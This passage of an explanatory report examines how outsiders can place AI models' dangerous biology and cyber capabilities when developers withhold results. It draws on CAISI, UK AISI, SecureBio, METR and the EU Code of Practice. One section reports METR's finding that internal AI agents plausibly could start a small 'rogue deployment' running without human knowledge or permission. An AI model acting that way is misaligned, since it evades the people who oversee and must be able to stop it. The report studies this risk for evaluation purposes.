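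A high VCT score gives an outsider good evidence that a model can help a novice answer questions like those in VCT, but much weaker evidence that the novice could do the work. This does not mean that current models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models, better tools or more practised users could increase the benefit.

### Using a low score to rule danger out

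A test may help show that a model is safe even if passing it does not show that a model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would almost certainly pass, then a model's failure is strong evidence that it is safe, even if many harmless models pass too.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose we think a model is as likely as not to be dangerous, and that 95% of dangerous models would pass a test, as would 60% of harmless ones. If the model passes, the probability that it is dangerous rises only from 50% to

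0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) ≈ 61%.

If it fails, the probability falls to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 11%.

The second result depends on strong elicitation. If poor prompts or a small token budget let only 60% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones pass, the probability that a model that failed is dangerous would be 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.70), or about 36%.

OpenAI uses a low score as evidence that a model is below its Critical level. In one test, the model sees the effects of about half of a set of mutations on a human protein and predicts the effects of the rest. This is easier than designing a biological threat from scratch, so OpenAI considers a poor result a sign that the model's most dangerous abilities may be limited. Astra scored 0.40, below the cut-off of 0.60, and also fell short on the other three Critical-level tests. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology.

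This is reasonable evidence for a "no", but only for the model and methods that OpenAI tested. The margin can also shrink quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model in OpenAI's comparison, scored 0.30 on the same protein test. A low score is informative only if the test works. Astra's 0% on OpenAI's retired protein-binding test was worse than guessing, so it would have offered little reassurance.

An outsider can apply the same reasoning to a public benchmark, and Epoch AI's researchers similarly argue for trusting low scores more than high ones. But leading models now pass the VCT cut-offs easily, so the method mostly works for weaker models, or for harder tests that outsiders cannot run.

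### The European rule on similarly safe models

The European Union's Code of Practice applies this reasoning to the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the Code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI law. The talk *The EU Code of Practice* presents the Code's exemption for models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model as one of the clauses that keep the Code focused on frontier models.

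An appendix to the Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives the conditions. They apply separately to each type of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The new model must meet all three:

1. **Scenarios.** The company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. **Benchmarks.** The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must cover both general ability and the specific risk. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
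3. **Other differences.** The company knows of no difference in capabilities, behavioural tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

A model that was on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference model without having had the Code's full risk assessment. A later model must have been through that assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. In either case, the company must also have enough information about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

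The exemption mainly reduces outside scrutiny. A company can skip independent testing before release, publishing a summary of its report, and giving evaluators free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. It must still run its own evaluations with strong elicitation and justify the comparison with the reference model in its report. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

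The benchmark condition would be very strict without some allowance for error. If a company compared two equally capable models on ten independent benchmarks, the chance that the new one would score lower on all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. But the Code does not put a number on "negligible". Two equally good models can easily differ by several points on VCT, and a company might call that negligible when an independent evaluator would not. The Code also tells companies to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and missing information, which should discourage generous readings.

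An outsider comparing two rival companies' closed models could at most satisfy the benchmark condition. The Code presumes that a company has enough information about its own models. It presumes the same about another model when the company has everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. Someone with only a system card and public scores has far less information than that.

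## Attempts to place models whose results are withheld

Several organisations have tried to place models whose results are withheld, usually with better evidence than a system card. Government institutes have run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own computers. Other testers have had access to closed models before release or to models that companies used only internally. In a few cases, the results show how inaccurate an outsider's estimate would have been if it had relied on public scores alone.

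### Open-weight models without a determination

Published risk assessments of new models seem to be rare. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on Chinese AI developers for a Russian security news site, reports nine public assessments before launch among 857 releases. A news site's count is only a rough guide, but it suggests why outside attempts to place models are in demand.

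The most systematic attempts come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In April 2026, CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: computer security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It also ran the American models itself instead of copying their developers' scores. It hosted DeepSeek's model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings and controlled the agent software and token budgets for all the models. To check the setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.

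According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. According to CAISI's figures, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. An outsider who trusted DeepSeek's choice of public benchmarks would have placed the model about six months too far ahead.

CAISI's scores suggest where the error came from. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model, is a useful comparison.

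| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| Average of three mathematics tests | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (reasoning) | 46% | 63% | No score |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | 32% | 46% | 32% |

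V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the last three tests, which DeepSeek's report did not include. On the science and mathematics tests, V4 Pro is level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead. But GPT-5.4 mini is also nearly level with Opus 4.6 on those tests, although CAISI rates it far lower overall. The tests barely separate strong models any more, so V4 Pro's good scores on them were weak evidence that it had caught up.

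Contamination may also have contributed, since two of the three tests on which V4 Pro did badly are not public. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap is almost as large on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which uses challenges from a public platform. DeepSeek may also have chosen benchmarks that suited its model. CAISI guarded against the same suspicion by committing to its list of tests before seeing the results.

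To combine the nine tests, CAISI uses a simpler relative of Epoch AI's method, in which every task has a difficulty but all tasks have the same slope. It converts the result to a scale on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro has 800 points and Opus 4.6 has 999, so Opus 4.6 has

10^(199/400) ≈ 3.1

times the odds. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving some task, Opus 4.6 has about a 76% chance.

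The eight-month lag depends on CAISI's choices too. CAISI gives each of the five fields equal weight, and an estimate based on mathematics alone would show no lag behind Opus 4.6. It also capped its agent tests at 500,000 or 1 million tokens, weighted by type. Britain's AI Security Institute found that newer models gain more from high token limits than older ones do, so a higher cap might well have changed the lag.

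Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and described its coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a lower estimate. In PortBench, a benchmark CAISI keeps private, models rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this benchmark than even Opus 4.6.

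Z.ai published no cybersecurity scores for GLM-5.2, so outsiders had no basis for projecting its cyber ability. CAISI placed that ability level with Opus 4.6, a model four months older. UK AISI placed it at the same level using its own narrow cyber tasks. In another comparison, UK AISI placed GLM-5.2 level with the older Opus 4.5. The two testers, whose tests partly differed, therefore agreed to within about three months, a smaller gap than the one between either developer's claims and CAISI's results.

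CAISI tried to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its customers. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores without that prompt were 5–10% lower.

However, the versions tested were not quite equivalent. CAISI had the American models' classifiers switched off but left every model's learned refusals in place. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, but CAISI did not test such a version. This probably matters little for cyber ability, because GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, but it could matter more in biology.

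### A small test of projection

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes ran ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known browser flaws into exploits, and "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. They did not name the American models in their headline comparison. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives those models' average score, which appears in the table.

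| Model | ExploitBench | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 |
| Most cyber-capable American models | 76.2% | 28.5 |

With these figures we can try out the inference from a public score. Suppose that Kimi K3's result on the simulated network were secret. A straight line through the other two rows rises by

(28.5 − 11) / (76.2 − 24) ≈ 0.34 steps per percentage point,

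so Kimi K3 would project to

11 + 0.34 × (32.2 − 24) ≈ 14 steps.

Kimi K3 actually reached 17 steps. The projection ranked the models correctly but was three steps too low, recovering less than half of Kimi K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2. The conditions were also easier than an outsider would normally face, because both tests concern hacking, the same institutes ran them, and the projection followed a line between a weaker and a stronger model rather than extending it past the strongest. It is also uncertain whether the two American averages cover exactly the same models.

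The ExploitBench score does not show a difference that matters more to a defender. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. Zero successes in 41 tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, still far below the American models' 49%. However, Kimi K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts. That result places the model only loosely, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

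UK AISI and CAISI reported that they could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of the way it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability comes from ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

### GLM-5.3 and the choice of public test

Where an outsider places Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, can depend heavily on which public score they pick. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that the model, launched in August, scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and 84.5% on CyberGym, where Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%.

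The first result would place GLM-5.3 level with Mythos 5. The second would place it lower. CAISI had measured Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier model, at 57.2% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 at 38.1%, so GLM-5.3 would sit just below Mythos Preview. (This assumes that Z.ai scored the test in the way CAISI did.)

Researchers at Anthropic then tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likened it to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits without human help. Its ExploitBench score had also placed it near Mythos Preview, while its score on CyberGym, which Anthropic has dropped as saturated, had placed it near a stronger model. An outsider could have guessed in advance that ExploitBench was the better guide, because it measures the ability to build exploits and was not yet saturated.

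Anthropic is not a neutral judge of GLM-5.3, because it sells competing models and has argued that such cyber abilities would spread. However, Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI, which had assessed the model twelve days earlier, also found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

### Fewer placements in biology

The evidence on biological danger from open-weight models is more limited. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI scored only compliance and level of detail, not whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence about the model's safeguards and not about its skill in biology.

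SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* comes closer to placing models by capability. It is mainly about refusals, but it puts closed models only about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability. SecureBio's ABC-Bench results for Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 are more specific. Both models beat the human experts' average on all three tasks.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, runs a monitoring platform in China that covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. It launched the project partly because developers' self-assessments lack a common standard and independent checks. Its first report, described in *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, tracked models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic. The report covers the third quarter of 2025, though, before any of the Chinese models discussed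 above came out.

None of these placements is a threshold determination. Placing a model "about level with Opus 4.6" indicates how dangerous it is only if the outsider also relies on Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 and the expert exercises and judgement behind it. Nobody has repeated those exercises on GLM-5.2.

### Thin cards from xAI and Google

xAI's card for Grok 4 leans on public benchmarks. Its two scores on the text-only questions in VCT, 60% and 71%, look extraordinary beside later ones. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, eight months after xAI's card, the new model scored 52.0% on the full test, higher than any leading model that SecureBio had tested before.

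Grok 4's 2025 score is higher than those of all these models, probably because xAI ran an easier test. xAI left out the questions with images, which may have raised the score, and it may also have asked for a single answer instead of every true statement. The score therefore supports few conclusions, even though it comes from a well-known benchmark with an impressive human comparison.

Grok 4's 43% on Cybench is easier to interpret, though only roughly. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it published Cybench scores for seven models, ranging from 16.7% to 73.5%. Grok 4 would rank fourth if added to the list. A score 7 points higher would rank it second, and one 4 points lower would rank it sixth. Differences in agent software or the number of attempts can easily change a score by that much, so we can say little more than that Grok 4 falls somewhere in the middle.

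Even a precise Cybench score would have been an unreliable guide to results on other cyber tests. Two of CAISI's seven models were about 1 point apart on CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can break into web applications, but 27 points apart on Cybench.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is a more successful case, since outsiders could use SecureBio's results to compare its biology skills with a rival's. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to outperform all the human experts on SecureBio's VCT comparison, and GPT-5.5 was the second.

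A model that beats every expert would almost certainly pass both Anthropic's and OpenAI's VCT cut-offs. The margin is wide enough that small differences in software, question set or refusals would not change the result.

An outsider has no comparable basis for predicting Gemini's score on OpenAI's private tacit-knowledge questions. Google's judgement depends on its own definitions and tests. If a card names a test without giving the result, outsiders learn which result to ask for, but they cannot tell whether the model passed narrowly or by a wide margin.

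### Models that companies use internally

Outsiders cannot test a model that stays inside a company, so they depend on someone the company lets in. The broadest attempt so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

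METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies had the ability, inclination and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to detect and stop it. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

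In some ways this is the ideal solution. A single tester, METR, examined the actual models instead of related public ones, and it ran its own evaluations on both internal and public models. But METR assessed companies rather than trying to place individual models, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. The report's conclusions don't show how Meta's best internal model compared with OpenAI's.

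The terms of access limited what the public could learn in other ways:

- A company could leave the exercise without any public notice until it had approved the release of its private information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves. METR announced a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim when it could not solidly defend the claim and did not need it for the main assessment.

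METR disclosed all of this itself and stands by its conclusions. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier agreements. But companies could withdraw without public notice, which makes it harder to generalise from the report. If a company with a worrying model had withdrawn, the report would have looked much the same, with one fewer participant.

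METR's later review of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied on a different kind of access, the 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied before release. A reviewer with such data can look for results that break from the earlier models' trend, as the Firefox exploit scores did, but has to expect false alarms. If each benchmark had a 5% chance of looking unusual by luck, about 11 of the 212 would. The scores also came from the developer, and the public has METR's conclusions but not the full set of scores.

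In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic took a third approach and gave scores for two unnamed, unreleased models on an internal test. Outsiders therefore have a private result but no public score to go with it, the reverse of the usual problem. They can rank the two models against any Claude model with a published score on the same test, but they cannot compare them with another company's models. Because the models are unnamed, outsiders also cannot tell whether either one was later released with its own system card.

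### One tester for several developers

In most of the successful placements above, one organisation ran all the models. SecureBio does this for biology on a public dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years of models. It uses a standardised pipeline with identical settings for each evaluation, and combines the results in an index built with Epoch AI's method.

This ensures that the models take the same test under mostly the same conditions. It also reduces noise. SecureBio averaged at least ten runs to get GPT-5.5's VCT score of 52.0%, and reports a margin of 0.3 points. That margin measures how much the average would vary on the same questions. A new set of equally difficult questions could shift the score by several points. SecureBio can therefore rank two models on VCT quite precisely and still be unsure which knows more virology.

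A model's score can change over time even when the tester is the same. CAISI's report of 8 July gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. The joint British and American assessment later that month gives the same model 24%. The difference would have little effect on GLM-5.2's rank, but it is better to compare models within one report where possible. Comparing scores from different testers is even less reliable. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, software and token budgets.

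The right version of the model is harder to get, because the developer decides what to provide. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its biology classifiers off, but its figures for GPT-5.4's refusals included the effect of classifiers, so it could not tell from the comparison how accurately GPT-5.5 would refuse after release. SecureBio's experts had similar trouble when they compared the two models in open-ended conversation.

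Access before release is also short. For GPT-5.5 it lasted one week. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published a summary on 2 December. One to three weeks is long enough for question sets and short agent tasks, but too short for anything like the eight-week laboratory trial with novices.

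The arrangement requires a company to give an outsider early access to a model with some or all of its safeguards removed, which is a security risk. It also requires the tester to keep its best questions secret, so the public has to trust the tester instead of the developer. That seems preferable, because SecureBio has no model of its own to sell and trusting it covers nine companies' results. But the arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill, and METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected the design of its pilot and some of its judgements.

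### Better reporting

An easier remedy is for developers to describe their own tests properly. STREAM is a standard for what a model report should disclose about its evaluations. Reed and colleagues compared the biology and chemistry sections of three cards from spring 2025 and found that 16 of the 23 criteria were each met, fully or partly, by at least one card. No card met the other seven, which included giving full details of elicitation, so even the three cards combined would have left out information that an outsider needs.

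Following such a disclosure standard would not make two tests comparable, but it would let readers see when they should not compare scores, such as when two companies use different answer formats. This would still help a lot, because much of the confusion over VCT, Cybench and refusals comes from omitted details that would fit in one or two sentences. An attacker or competitor would learn almost nothing from attempt counts and token limits. Sample questions, prompts and lists of a model's specific weaknesses are more sensitive, and some of them should probably go only to trusted reviewers.

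A common tester or a reporting standard can show whether public scores predict private ones only if somebody also publishes results from the private test. Developers can most easily publish such results for open-weight models, as Anthropic did for GLM-5.3 and OpenAI did when it released gpt-oss.

| Repair | Premises it helps to secure | Cost in secrecy and access |
|---|---|---|
| One tester runs all the models | Same test; same conditions; same model, if developers supply equivalent versions | Outsiders get early access to models with fewer safeguards; questions stay secret |
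| Cards follow a reporting standard | None directly, but readers can check whether the test, conditions and model match | Very low for settings and budgets; higher for prompts and questions |
| Developers run private tests on rivals' open-weight models | Public score predicts private result | Low; developers publish scores but keep the questions |
| A reviewer sees confidential results | Same model; public score predicts private result, within one company; possibly private result settles the threshold | Companies share secrets with the reviewer; the public sees only part of the evidence |

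Confidential review would help the threshold premise least. A reviewer could read a developer's reasons for a determination and say whether the evidence supports them, but each company would still have its own thresholds. Those thresholds would be easier to compare if companies agreed on how to measure "uplift", the amount a model adds to what people can do without it. NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, has drafted practices for uplift evaluations and is taking public comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.
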